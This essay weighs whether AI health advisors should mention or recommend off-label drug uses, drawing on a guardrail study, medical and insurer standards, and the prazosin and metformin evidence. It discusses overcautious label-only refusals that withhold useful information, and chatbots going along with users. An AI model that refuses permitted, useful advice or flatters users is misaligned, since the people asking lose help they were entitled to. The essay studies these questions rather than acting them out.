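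Accountability matters more when a single answer replaces several sources. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025), a commentary on Google's AI summaries, argues that regulators should treat such summaries as digital health communication and hold them to standards of transparency and accuracy. It also criticizes the summaries for losing the balance between official guidelines and a patient's circumstances. Limiting AI advice to approved uses wouldn't restore that balance.

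Auditing whether an AI advisor stays within approved uses is easier than auditing whether its advice benefits patients, because a compliance audit measures less. An advisor could pass every compliance test while leaving thousands of patients unaware of a useful drug. The auditor would also have to choose which country's approvals to apply, since the same metformin recommendation may be within approved uses in the United Kingdom but outside them in the United States.

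### How the filter works

Lopez-Martinez built a program to detect breaches of such a rule. The setting is an online shop where a customer uploads a picture of a medicine's label and asks a chatbot about it. Suppose the medicine is prazosin, which the FDA has approved for high blood pressure. The customer asks, with a spelling mistake, whether it helps with bad dreams after trauma, and the chatbot replies that prazosin is a good choice for nightmares in post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The program then takes four steps:

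1. It corrects the spelling of the customer's question, using a model made for clinical text.
2. It extracts drug names and diseases from the chatbot's answer, using one small language model for each. Here it should find prazosin and PTSD nightmares.
3. It matches these names to entries in FDALabel, the FDA's database of more than 147,000 product labels. The program represents each name as a list of numbers, so that names with similar meanings have similar numbers, and picks the closest entry. "High blood pressure" can then match "hypertension".
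4. It looks up the approved uses of the drug in the question. If the answer contains a disease that isn't among them, another language model judges whether the answer recommends the drug for it. If so, the program flags the answer.

A company could use the program to hold back or rewrite a flagged answer before the customer sees it. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024), a paper on monitoring drug side effects, distinguishes "hard" guardrails, which give a yes-or-no result, from "soft" ones, which estimate the probability of an error. The label rule resembles a hard guardrail because a use is either on the list or not, but the program relies on models that can make mistakes when finding the disease, matching it to the list or recognising a recommendation.

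### The 2024 test

Lopez-Martinez tested the program on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that newer models have long since surpassed. The test combined 100 question templates with each of 143 known off-label uses of 35 products. The program flagged 15.4% of the answers to the resulting 14,300 questions.

Human annotators checked the program's results on 2,000 randomly chosen answers. Of the answers the program flagged, 85.75% were off-label recommendations (its precision), and it flagged 80.47% of all the off-label recommendations in the sample (its recall).

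These figures allow an estimate of how often Claude actually recommended an off-label use. Multiplying the flagged share by the precision gives the share of answers that the program flagged correctly:

0.154 × 0.8575 ≈ 0.132

Those answers are only 80.47% of the off-label recommendations, so dividing by the recall gives the total:

0.132 ÷ 0.8047 ≈ 0.164

If the checked sample is representative, about 2,350 of the answers (about 16.4%) were off-label recommendations. The program caught about 1,890 of them, missed about 460, and wrongly flagged about 310 other answers.

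Claude did not recommend the off-label use in about five out of six answers, although the questions invited it to. The 16.4% of answers that did recommend it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users received such advice, because every question concerned a known off-label use.

### What the filter catches

The program's precision measures how well it finds off-label recommendations, which are not always harmful. For example, it flagged citalopram for panic disorder. The FDA has approved citalopram only for depression, but doctors commonly prescribe it for panic disorder too. The FDA has approved sertraline, a closely related antidepressant, for panic disorder, and the British label for citalopram includes panic disorder. Lopez-Martinez acknowledges that doctors often have this kind of reason for prescribing a drug off-label, such as its similarity to one already approved for the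 condition.

Other flagged uses are more doubtful, such as quetiapine, an antipsychotic with serious side effects, for insomnia, and lorazepam, a sedative that can make confusion worse, for delirium. The program gives all of these the same flag. A company that blocked every flagged answer would remove the reasonable advice about citalopram along with the risky advice about lorazepam.

The program also lets some dangerous answers through because it doesn't check age, sex, dose or contraindications. If a user with severe kidney failure asked about metformin for type 2 diabetes, an answer recommending it would pass, because type 2 diabetes is on the label. The program would flag an answer that is safer for this user, which says metformin can help prevent diabetes but is unsafe with failing kidneys.

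Two months later, Lopez-Martinez described a broader check in *Trustworthiness in Medical Product Question Answering by Large Language Models*. The program splits an answer into single claims, about 28 on average, and sorts them by topic. It then compares claims about uses, warnings and side effects with the drug's full label. On a test set of 906 pairs of claims and labels, its overall precision was 0.88 and its recall 0.87. It should do better on contraindications, but it may still miss the kind of error that ANSM reported, because it skips claims outside its three topics and US labels put dosing in a separate section.

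Checking so many claims also makes the program more likely to reject sound answers, because it rejects the whole answer if it finds one contradiction. If it wrongly rejected 1% of sound claims, and these errors were independent, it would reject more than a fifth of answers that contained no mistakes.

### A crude rule against unreliable judgment

Defenders can accept all this and still prefer the rule. They only have to show that AI systems would do more harm by choosing among off-label options than by leaving them all out.

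Suppose an advisor considers 100 off-label options, of which 50 would help the patient and 50 would do harm. It recommends 45 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones. This is better than recommending none unless a bad option does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a good one does good. If it recommends 30 of the bad ones, that threshold falls to 1.5. These numbers are invented, but the actual disagreement also depends on how many off-label options are good, how well the advisor tells good from bad, and how much worse it is to recommend a bad option than to miss a good one.

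Defenders of this limit can point to evidence that AI advisors have poor judgment. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, gave a dangerously high dose and misread research. *Fine-grained Alignment of Large Language Models for General Medication Recommendation without Overprescription* (2025) reports that some older open models often classified off-label uses as approved, and a model that makes this mistake can't warn a user that a use is off-label. Paola's *AI chatbots ‘insufficient’ source for meds info* (2026) reports that answers from Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini to clinical questions about medicines were "typically suboptimal" but mostly carried a low risk of harm.

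Much of this evidence applies equally to approved uses. A chatbot can give the wrong dose of a drug for its main indication, and limiting advice to approved uses won't prevent that. The evidence more directly supports checking AI advice against a reliable source, as several recent critics recommend. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* concludes that chatbots shouldn't guide prescribing unless a qualified professional verifies the result. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found that chatbot answers were highly accurate but only moderately complete. It recommends that models for clinical care follow regulatory standards and draw on databases that experts keep under review. Such a database could include the compendia as well as the labels.

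Pharmacists have mostly defended the role of professionals. In Redacción Médica's *Farmacéuticos alertan sobre ChatGPT* (2026), Spanish pharmacy owners report customers asking about conditions that ChatGPT has "diagnosed", and warn of medication errors, drug interactions and late diagnoses. Farhat's *Don't Blindly Trust AI for Medicine Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the Pharmacy Council of India has cautioned against prescribing based on AI suggestions and called for government action. These objections apply equally to AI advice about approved and off-label uses.

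Lopez-Martinez also took a less strict position in the second paper, advising against off-label promotion "without medical supervision or adequate warnings". Under that wording, a chatbot could perhaps tell the American with prediabetes that metformin is worth discussing with a doctor, if it added that the FDA hasn't approved this use and that the drug is dangerous for people with severe kidney disease.

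## The case for recommending the best-supported option

Doctors often prescribe drugs outside their approved uses, and their professional bodies accept this when the evidence supports it. The case for letting AI advisors recommend off-label options rests largely on that precedent. If a careful doctor would raise metformin with an American with prediabetes, then an AI advisor should raise it too and say that the use is off-label.

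The precedent for recommending the best-supported option is in the standards set for doctors, since their actual prescribing is less sound. *Informed Consent for Off-Label Use of Prescription Medications* (Mithani, 2012) cites a survey that found little or no scientific support for 73% of off-label prescriptions. An AI advisor that imitated doctors' prescribing would repeat many poorly supported choices.

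### What professional bodies ask of doctors

The American Medical Association's *Upholding Physician Autonomy in Evidence-Based Off-Label Prescribing and Condemning Pharmaceutical Price Manipulation* (2024), a draft resolution, reprints the association's long-standing policy on off-label use. The association supports such use when it rests on "sound scientific evidence or sound medical opinion". This is a fairly loose test, because a doctor could meet it with medical opinion alone. The association also holds doctors responsible for interpreting whatever they read about a drug, including material from its manufacturer.

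The American Academy of Pediatrics separates evidence from approval because companies have tested so few drugs in children. Its policy statement, *Off-label use of drugs in children* (2014), explains that "off-label" does not imply an improper, illegal, contraindicated or investigational use. According to Healio's *AAP updates off-label drug-use policy* (2014), fewer than half of products then had labelling for children, and the academy called evidence, "not label indication", the gold standard for treatment decisions. The academy also urged hospitals and insurers not to rely on labelling alone when deciding which drugs to stock or pay for.

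The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry is more specific. AACAP's *Off-Label Prescribing*, which its council approved in 2018, lists six situations in which off-label treatment is part of the standard of care:

- The drug has a solid evidence base.
- It has better evidence of benefit or safety than an approved drug.
- An approved drug has failed to control the child's symptoms or has caused unacceptable side effects.
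- The FDA has approved no treatment for the child's condition.
- The child needs the drug to control another drug's side effects.
- The child is younger than the approved age.

Adding aripiprazole when a standard antidepressant has only partly relieved a child's OCD would fit the list from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry. But the list joins its items with "and/or", so a child who is merely younger than the drug's approved age range could qualify without solid evidence for the treatment.

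British guidance gives approval more weight. In *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices*, the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, says they should usually keep to a medicine's licence, the British equivalent of FDA approval. A doctor may prescribe off-label, or prescribe a product with no British licence, after assessing the patient and concluding that this is necessary to meet the patient's needs. For example, the licensed dose may be wrong for the patient, or the licensed product may be out of stock.

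The test in the General Medical Council's current guidance is whether off-label prescribing is necessary. Read strictly, this would prevent a British doctor from choosing an off-label drug just because it had slightly better evidence than a licensed drug that would do the job. The GMC once considered a looser test. According to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, a consultation draft would have allowed off-label prescribing where authoritative guidelines led a doctor to judge a medicine to be as safe and effective as a licensed one. At the time, the British National Formulary, the country's standard prescribing reference, already contained more than 200 off-label recommendations.

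The American standards therefore fit an AI advisor that ranks options by evidence, while the GMC's fit one that considers licensed options first and looks further when none suits the person. Both would allow an advisor to recommend options outside their approved uses.

The GMC also attaches duties to the freedom it allows. Before proposing or prescribing an unlicensed medicine, a doctor must be satisfied that there is enough evidence or experience to show it is safe and effective. The doctor must oversee the patient's care, monitoring and follow-up, or arrange for a suitable colleague to do so, and must record the prescription, giving reasons for it when departing from common practice. *Off-label or unlicensed use of medicines*, from the MHRA, the British drug regulator, adds a responsibility to report suspected side effects, as doctors do for licensed uses.

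Furey and Wilkins (2016), in *Prescribing “Off-Label”*, apply similar standards to an invented case. Maxine, who is 89 and has dementia, grows confused and paranoid and lashes out at her family. Her psychiatrist prescribes olanzapine, an antipsychotic. At the time, the FDA had approved no drug for these symptoms. Randomised trials suggested that antipsychotics helped modestly, and guidelines supported them when other measures had failed, but the label warned that they increase the risk of death in people with dementia. Leaving Maxine untreated also carried risks, including a move to a nursing home and possibly faster decline. Furey and Wilkins judge the prescription reasonable if measures such as reassurance and redirection have failed, or if her symptoms have become dangerous or very distressing.

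### Telling patients that a use is off-label

Maxine's psychiatrist told her that olanzapine was not really meant for her symptoms, but he did not tell her that the FDA had never approved it for them. US law did not require him to. Furey and Wilkins report that courts have generally found no duty to tell patients about a drug's regulatory status. Mithani describes one such case, *Alvarez v. Smith*, in which surgeons put screws into patients' spines although the FDA had approved the screws only for arms and legs. More than 2,000 patients said they had been injured. The court sided with the doctors, relying on an earlier ruling that a use is not shown to be risky or untried just because the label doesn't mention it.

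Opponents of compulsory disclosure make a similar argument. They regard off-label status as a regulatory fact from which patients learn nothing about medical risk. Disclosing it, they argue, may distract patients from facts that do bear on risk and might frighten some into refusing the best treatment.

Wilkes and Johns (2008), in *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making*, think doctors should have to tell patients when they prescribe a drug for an unapproved use. Patients assume that a regulator has approved the drug for their condition and that research supports it, so a doctor who says nothing leaves them with a false belief. Their example is a 47-year-old man with back pain whose doctor prescribes gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, and tells him only to take it three times a day. A reasonable person would want to know that the FDA had not approved gabapentin for back pain and that no reliable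 research supported using it for that. Disclosure might frighten patients, but Wilkes and Johns point out that surgeons have to explain surgery even though it is frightening too.

They would have doctors discuss at least four things:

1. whether the FDA has approved the drug for this condition;
2. whether an approved alternative exists, including a generic one;
3. whether the off-label drug has advantages over approved alternatives;
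4. whether credible research supports the off-label use.

Under guidance from Britain's General Medical Council, what doctors should tell patients about an unlicensed use of a medicine depends on the circumstances. If authoritative guidelines support the use, doctors can explain in general terms why the medicine isn't licensed for it. If the use isn't routine, or a suitable licensed medicine is available, they should tell the patient that the use is unlicensed and give their reasons for prescribing it. In an emergency, or when there is no realistic alternative and the information would probably cause distress, they may not need to mention the lack of a licence.

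An AI advisor has less excuse than a doctor for not saying that a use is off-label. It can check the label in moments, and the person may need to know before asking a doctor or insurer about the drug. But "off-label" alone is a poor warning, because the term covers both metformin for prediabetes and leucovorin for autism. The fourth item on Wilkes and Johns's list distinguishes these uses. A good answer about metformin would therefore say that the use is off-label and give the trial results, including the lifestyle programme's advantage over the drug.

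### How insurers judge off-label cancer drugs

Because US insurers pay for off-label treatments, they must also decide which ones have enough support. Their system for doing this is most developed in cancer care. If a recognised compendium supports an off-label use of a cancer drug and none opposes it, Medicare cannot refuse coverage solely because the label omits that use.

*Update to the List of Compendia as Authoritative Sources* (2015) explains how CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, uses the five compendia it recognises. Each compendium rates drug uses in its own way, so CMS sets out which ratings count for or against a use.

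| Compendium | Counts as support | Counts as opposition |
|---|---|---|
| National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) | Category 1 or 2A | Category 3 |
| DrugDex | Class I, IIa or IIb | Class III |
| American Hospital Formulary Service | Supportive text | Text that does not support the use |
| Clinical Pharmacology | Supportive text | Text that does not support the use |
| Lexi-Drugs | "Off-Label" with Evidence Level A | "Unsupported" |

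Medicare generally accepts an off-label use if one compendium rates it favourably, but a single unfavourable rating blocks it, even if the other four compendia are favourable. The FDA or CMS can also block it by identifying the use as not indicated. A compendium that doesn't discuss the use counts neither for nor against it. Some ratings, such as the NCCN's Category 2B, are classed as neither favourable nor unfavourable, so compendia have intermediate grades that US labels lack.

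If no compendium supports a use, the contractors that process Medicare claims can look for support in 26 named medical journals. They consider whether the patients and drug combinations in the studies resemble the case before them, and whether the results matter to patients. Large non-randomised trials can count, but case reports generally can't. On this point, Medicare is stricter than the FDA was when it approved leucovorin for the folate disorder.

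Private insurers use similar rules with different thresholds. AmeriHealth accepts a Class I or IIa rating in DrugDex as sufficient for a cancer drug, while Medicare also accepts Class IIb. The rules also differ for conditions other than cancer. CMS's *Technical Revision Only to the Medicare Benefit Policy (MBP) Manual* (2024) directs contractors to consider the major compendia, authoritative literature and accepted medical practice, but gives no formula. Under Medicare's separate drug plans (Part D), Excellus BCBS does not use the NCCN compendium or Lexi-Drugs for non-cancer conditions.

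Compendia can recognise new uses faster than the FDA. In *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* (2000), the economist Alexander Tabarrok reports a study which found that one leading compendium listed new uses of old drugs an average of two and a half years before the FDA approved them. The comparison can include only uses that the FDA eventually approved, so it doesn't show how often the compendium endorsed a use that later failed. The publisher has since discontinued the compendium.

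Besides speed, Medicare's advisers wanted compendia to have published criteria for weighing evidence, explicit "not recommended" and "equivocal" listings, and public disclosure of conflicts of interest, according to CMS's *Compendia 1861 (t)(2)*. CMS treats these qualities as guidance and accepts that individual compendia may follow them differently.

A good argument for limiting AI advice to the label is that outsiders can audit such a limit. The compendia weaken this argument because auditors can look up their ratings too. A developer could let its advisor recommend only uses that are on the label or rated favourably, and a program like Lopez-Martinez's could flag everything else. The auditors might need subscriptions and a rule for when compendia disagree, but Medicare already has such a rule.

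### What silence costs the person asking

A person who asks an AI advisor about prediabetes wants to know what would help, even if no company has applied to add that use to a drug's label. Doctors owe their duty to the patient, and the American Academy of Pediatrics says the purpose of off-label use is to benefit the individual. People bring the same questions to AI advisors, hoping for the same help, which is a reason to expect similar loyalty from the advisors.

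Wilkes and Johns explain that informed consent already requires doctors to describe the alternatives to a treatment and their pros and cons. A doctor who knew that metformin might help a heavy 40-year-old with prediabetes, but mentioned only exercise, would arguably fall short of that requirement.

A rough calculation illustrates the harm of not mentioning metformin. Suppose 1,000 people with prediabetes ask an advisor what to do, and 30% of them would develop diabetes within several years without medication. If hearing about metformin leads 100 of them to take it, about 30 of those 100 would otherwise have developed diabetes, and a 31% reduction in risk would prevent or delay about nine of those cases. The 31% comes from a trial, but the other figures are invented. Some of the 100 would also have side effects. The expected benefit of one conversation is small, but it adds up across a popular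 chatbot's users.

Delays in approval make this problem worse. According to Tabarrok, the FDA took less than ten months to approve acyclovir, an antiviral drug, for its original use, but nearly seven years to approve it for shingles. Mithani gives the example of aspirin. Research in the 1980s showed that it could help prevent heart attacks and strokes, and doctors could prescribe it for that purpose, but by his account the FDA did not approve that use until 1998. An advisor limited to approved uses would not have recommended aspirin for prevention during those years. For an old generic drug such as metformin, approval of a new use might never come, because no company has a reason to apply.

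People without a specialist probably lose most when an AI advisor doesn't mention off-label options. The AAMC, which represents US medical schools, describes a paediatrician who sent a three-year-old to an allergist for help choosing a drug and dose, because "whatever we put her on is very likely going to be off-label". Other doctors consult handbooks, colleagues and professional networks. Patients whose doctors lack the time or contacts may never hear of the same options. The clinics where so few people with prediabetes received metformin served poorer communities.

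Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, are wary of AI advice on medicines but accept that it may give people who have no doctor, or cannot afford a specialist, information they would not otherwise have. However, these people also have the least help if the information is wrong, and they still need someone to write the prescription. The gain is therefore clearest for people who can see a general doctor but not a specialist. They can bring the name of a drug to an appointment, and a doctor who had not thought of it can look it up. Greg Dollman, an adviser at the British medical defence organisation MDDUS, tells doctors who refuse such a request to explain why, explore other options and mention the right to a second opinion.

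Adults also have a claim to know their options, including those an advisor would not choose. Tabarrok observes that a professor and a star athlete with the same disease may reasonably want different treatments, because a side effect that hardly troubles one could end the other's career. The GMC requires doctors to answer patients' questions about medicines "fully and honestly", and an AI advisor is usually answering a question too.

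This argument from autonomy supports mentioning an option more than recommending it. An advisor can respect a person's right to know about metformin by naming the drug and its risks. To recommend it, the advisor also needs reason to think it suits that person.

### The economists' argument

Tabarrok starts with an oddity in US law, which requires proof that a new drug works for its first use but not for uses doctors find later. In the mid-1970s, large studies suggested that the heart drug alprenolol could cut deaths after a heart attack by 40%. The FDA had not approved alprenolol for any use, so American doctors could not prescribe it. They could still prescribe propranolol, a close chemical relative, because the FDA had approved it for other heart conditions.

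Tabarrok sees off-label prescribing as a working example of medicine without the FDA's efficacy requirement. He concludes that it gets treatments to patients sooner and gives doctors more choice, with little loss of safety, and that the US should therefore drop the requirement for new drugs too.

In *Do Off-Label Drug Practices Argue against FDA Efficacy Requirements?* (2008), Klein and Tabarrok surveyed about 500 doctors online. Almost all opposed requiring proof of efficacy for off-label uses, but most wanted to keep the requirement for new drugs. Klein and Tabarrok then asked the doctors whether these views were inconsistent, received hundreds of written replies, and considered whether many of the doctors were biased towards the status quo.

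The doctors' position is more coherent than the question implies. Doctors learn a good deal about a drug's dosing and side effects from the trials for its first approval, which makes later off-label use safer. The approval requirement gives companies a reason to run those trials. If the US abolished it, doctors would know less about new drugs from the start, and off-label prescribing might work less well.

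Tabarrok's evidence that off-label use does little harm is also open to dispute. Opponents often cite fen-phen, a combination of two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine. The FDA had approved each drug for short-term use, but never the combination. In 1997 the Mayo Clinic reported heart-valve disease in 24 women who had taken it, and fenfluramine left the market within months. Tabarrok replies that the evidence pointed to fenfluramine itself, which the FDA had approved in 1973, so approval had failed to protect patients. That is a fair criticism of approval, but it doesn't fully defend off-label prescribing, because he says himself that the combination led to a large increase in prescriptions, which would have exposed many more people to the harmful drug.

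He also prefers to call a use "off-label" only if it follows the practice of an accepted medical community, and treats other departures from the label as improper prescribing. This definition may exclude some of the worst uses from his assessment.

His account of incentives is more persuasive. A regulator can make two kinds of mistake, approving a harmful drug or rejecting a good one. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified and their families complain, but people who die because a good drug was delayed usually never find out. Officials therefore have reason to be too cautious. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, also conclude that the FDA gives far more weight to errors of commission than to errors of omission, partly to avoid blame.

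AI companies have a similar incentive. A user harmed by a chatbot's bad advice may go to a reporter or sue, but a user who never heard of metformin wouldn't know to complain. A developer could therefore adopt a label-only rule to protect itself, even if the rule did users more harm than good.

The case for AI advisors recommending unapproved uses depends on only a modest part of this argument, that FDA approval is not the only good evidence that a drug works. The compendia support this claim, and people can accept it without wanting to abolish the FDA's powers. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a hostile assessment of the agency, argues that a voluntary, competitive system would better weigh the costs and benefits of testing, but even it does not call testing before sale unnecessary.

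But when Tabarrok defends letting companies promote off-label uses, he relies on doctors to stop useless drugs from reaching patients, through what he calls the "sieve of physician judgment." We can't infer from his argument how well the off-label system he admires would work if patients took advice from a chatbot instead of a doctor.

### What a doctor does that a chatbot cannot

A doctor who prescribes off-label examines the patient, follows up and answers for the result, and a chatbot does none of these. Critics can therefore accept the professional bodies' guidance on off-label prescribing and still deny that it applies to AI. The GMC allows doctors to propose or prescribe treatment only when they have "adequate knowledge of the patient's health", so an AI advisor could not satisfy this rule just by leaving the prescription to someone else.

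The reply is that these differences affect how an AI advisor should recommend a drug, and what referral should go with it, but do not require it to stay silent. The GMC's guidance on unlicensed medicines covers people who propose a prescription to somebody else. They must make sure that the other person knows the medicine is unlicensed, and why. An AI advisor could do much the same for the American with prediabetes. It could ask about age, weight, kidney disease and other medicines, and then say that metformin is worth raising with a doctor, that the use is off-label, and that the doctor should test the person's kidneys first. The doctor would then decide whether to prescribe it, and follow up.

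The reply works well for metformin, because the main relevant facts are easy to report or test, and the person needs a prescription. It works less well for Maxine, because whether olanzapine was reasonable depended on how dangerous her outbursts were, what her family had already tried and how much of the decision she could understand. Her daughter could describe some of this to a chatbot, but a clinician who met them both would judge it better. An advisor might still mention that doctors sometimes use antipsychotics for such symptoms, and explain the increased risk of death, without recommending olanzapine for Maxine.

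A doctor's follow-up protects the individual patient but adds little to general knowledge. According to *FDA Involvement in Off-Label Use* (2017), nobody systematically collects the outcomes of off-label treatment, and doctors mostly learn from the unrepresentative patients they happen to see. A chatbot provides neither benefit unless the person comes back and reports what happened.

The reply also depends on people seeing a doctor before they act. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users, or roughly 170 people, had changed their medications because of its answers. Some may have spoken to a doctor first, but probably not all of them did.

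Even a patient who does see a doctor may arrive with a firm opinion. Etkin and Joralemon argue that AI advice differs from a medical website because it seems tailored to the person and patients can question the chatbot about its reasoning. They add that chatbots tend to go along with users, and that patients tend to resist correction of advice they found themselves. A doctor who thinks metformin is wrong for someone might then have to argue against an answer the person has spent an hour refining. An advisor could reduce this problem by presenting the drug as something to ask the doctor about and listing the findings that would rule it out.

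Accountability is harder to fix by rewording the advice. A doctor who prescribes metformin becomes responsible for that decision, but a referral can't transfer responsibility to a doctor the person never visits. Courts have not settled what the developer would owe. Someone with prediabetes whose spouse takes metformin for type 2 diabetes could read the advisor's recommendation, skip the kidney test and start taking the spouse's tablets that evening.

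## The case for varying the advice with the user and the stakes

Suggesting metformin carries little risk when the person has to see a doctor to get it, and more when they could take a spouse's tablets from the bathroom cabinet. People who take an intermediate position want an AI advisor to respond to such differences. They think it should disclose that a use is off-label and give that fact some weight, but decide whether to recommend, mention or withhold the option based on the strength of the evidence, how reversible the harm would be, whether a prescriber has to agree first, and who is asking.

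### How the four factors work

The evidence mostly determines how firmly the advisor should speak. The advisor can recommend an option that good trials support, mention one on which trials disagree, and advise against one that has failed. It should demand more evidence when the harm may be irreversible. Dizziness from a blood pressure drug usually passes once the person stops taking it, so moderate evidence may be enough to suggest the drug. Olanzapine raises the risk of death in people with dementia, so an advisor should want much better evidence before proposing it to a family.

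A prescriber can lower the confidence that the advisor needs. Suppose a drug does one unit of good if it suits the person and three units of harm if it doesn't. If the person can act alone, the advisor should suggest the drug only when the probability *p* that it suits them satisfies

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 3

which means that *p* must exceed 75%. Now suppose a doctor would block two-thirds of the unsuitable suggestions and none of the suitable ones. The expected harm of an unsuitable suggestion falls from three units to one, and the threshold falls to 50%. If the doctor also turned down half of the suitable suggestions, the threshold would rise again to about 67%. A doctor who refused both kinds equally often would leave it at 75%. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that a prescription requirement justifies bolder advice only if doctors are better than chance at telling good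 suggestions from bad ones.

The user's role affects which details are useful. A psychiatrist can act on a starting dose and a schedule for raising it, whereas a patient has more use for the drug's name, its risks and questions to ask at an appointment. A caregiver may know how someone sleeps but not what else they take.

| Option | Evidence | Serious harm to consider | Prescriber needed? | Advice to a patient or caregiver |
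|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin for prediabetes | Strong | Lactic acidosis, mainly in severe kidney failure | Yes | Recommend raising it with a doctor, and explain the kidney risk |
| A spouse's metformin for prediabetes | Strong | The same, with nobody checking the kidneys | No | Advise against taking it before seeing a doctor |
| Prazosin for nightmares after trauma | Mixed | A fall in blood pressure, with dizziness or fainting | Yes | Mention it, and explain that trials disagree |
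| Olanzapine for aggression in dementia | Modest benefit | Death | Yes | Mention it only if other measures have failed, and begin with the risk |

### The audit authors' three policies

Flathers and colleagues audited 41 models on mental health cases and discussed three possible policies for how an advisor should treat different users. They caution that their results can't establish what models should recommend, or whether the answer should depend on the user's role.

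Under the most conservative approach, models would recommend no mental health treatments, even for educational purposes. Every answer would refer the user to a professional and state that the model isn't a doctor. Flathers and colleagues doubt that this is the best course, because users can easily find the same information through web search, and companies have spent two decades learning to influence search results.

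Another policy would give clinicians the information and lay users a referral. Models already do something like this, though no one has clearly decided that they should. To do it deliberately, a developer would need either a restricted product that identifies its users or a model that infers a user's background from the text. Flathers and colleagues call such inference "adversarially brittle", meaning users can easily defeat it, and warn that it could be unfair.

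For now, they favour giving everyone cautious educational information, monitoring whether the options are clinically well supported, and auditing the models often. They leave open who should decide how much clinical support is enough.

The four-factor policy is closest to this last one. It lets the user's role change the detail and wording of an answer, but a patient would normally hear about the same well-supported options as a doctor.

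Flathers and colleagues add that, under any of these policies except silence, a recommendation is safe only if the model has correctly recognised the person's condition. In their PTSD case, only the clinician names the diagnosis. This is a good reason for a model to be more tentative with the patient, however much it trusts patients to handle information.

### The evidence on prazosin

Prazosin, the blood pressure drug from Lopez-Martinez's online shop example, is a harder case than metformin because its trial results conflict. The drug blocks receptors that respond to adrenaline and related chemicals. This relaxes blood vessels, and researchers hoped it would also calm the overarousal that accompanies traumatic nightmares.

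In six short, early controlled trials, prazosin modestly reduced nightmares and improved sleep, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The trials had about 280 participants in total, most of them military veterans. According to MDedge, the American Psychiatric Association and the British Association for Psychopharmacology later included the drug among their first-line recommendations for PTSD.

Then a larger trial found no benefit. In *Trial of Prazosin for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in Military Veterans* (2018), Murray Raskind and colleagues randomly assigned 304 veterans with chronic PTSD and frequent nightmares to prazosin or a placebo for 26 weeks. They raised the dose over five weeks, to a maximum of 20 mg a day for men and 12 mg for women. After ten weeks, improvement on a nightmare scale from 0 to 8 differed by only 0.2 points between the groups (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.8).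 Sleep quality and overall improvement were also about the same in both groups, and all three measures were still similar at 26 weeks.

The trial may have enrolled the wrong patients. It excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, substance dependence or unstable lives, and the researchers thought these criteria might have contributed to the negative result (Neurology Reviews, 2018). Raskind told Reuters Health that prazosin probably helps some veterans with more severe PTSD, who thrash in their sleep and wake up sweating (HMP Global Learning Network). The researchers had excluded these veterans for safety reasons. His explanation is plausible, but he offered it after seeing the result, and the trial provides no evidence on whether the drug is safe for the people he thinks it helps.

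Later reviews have been more favourable. CFPCLearn's *Treatment of PTSD Nightmares*, an evidence summary for Canadian family doctors, found seven systematic reviews from the past five years, all reporting that prazosin reduced nightmares. But reviews of the same drug largely pool the same trials, so the seven are not independent confirmations. Of the seven trials that used the 0-to-8 scale, four found prazosin better by 1.5 to 2.9 points and three, including Raskind's large one, found no difference. An effect of 1.5 points lies well outside the large trial's confidence interval, so that trial wasn't too small to detect it. Either prazosin works for some groups of patients and not others, or the smaller trials overstated its benefit.

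The Carlat Report's *Best Evidence-Based Pharmacotherapy Options for Sleep in PTSD* describes the broadest of these reviews, in which Lappas and colleagues compared drugs for sleep problems in PTSD across 99 trials with 10,481 participants. They concluded that prazosin may be the most effective drug for nightmares. They estimated the benefit at 0.44 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04, which is almost nothing, to 0.84.

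Official guidance has also shifted, perhaps unexpectedly, in prazosin's favour. In 2017, before the large trial was published, the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense found insufficient evidence for or against using prazosin for nightmares. Five years after the trial failed, the departments' *Management of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder and Acute Stress Disorder* (2023) made a weak recommendation for this use, though it still suggested against prazosin as a treatment for PTSD as a whole. Paula Schnurr, one of the guideline's authors, stressed in I.M. Matters' *Everyday symptoms could point to potential PTSD* (2024) that the recommendation was weak, "but it is a recommendation to use it".

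An advisor that bases its wording on guideline grades would therefore have described prazosin differently in 2017 and 2023. Grades change partly because of new trials, but the departments also applied their grading method more strictly in 2023, which they say weakened some recommendations even though the evidence was similar. Fluoxetine, for example, went from a strong recommendation for PTSD to no recommendation for or against it. A developer that adopts the four-factor policy has to choose whose grades to use and keep them up to date.

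### Three answers to the same patient

Suppose an American with diagnosed PTSD has had nightmares for years and asks an AI advisor whether prazosin would help.

An advisor limited to approved uses might reply: "Prazosin is a treatment for high blood pressure, and I can't recommend it for nightmares. The FDA has approved sertraline and paroxetine for PTSD. A doctor can advise you on those and on talking therapies."

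An AI advisor that recommends the best-supported option might say, "Prazosin has the best evidence of any drug for nightmares after trauma, so I suggest asking your doctor about trying it. This use is off-label, and the largest trial found no benefit. Trauma-focused therapy has stronger evidence for PTSD overall, so I suggest pursuing that too if you can."

Under the four-factor policy, the answer might be: "Some doctors prescribe prazosin off-label for nightmares, but trials disagree about whether it works, and it usually isn't the first treatment to try. It can lower your blood pressure and make you dizzy, so your doctor should know about any other medicines you take. If you haven't had trauma-focused therapy, you could ask about that first."

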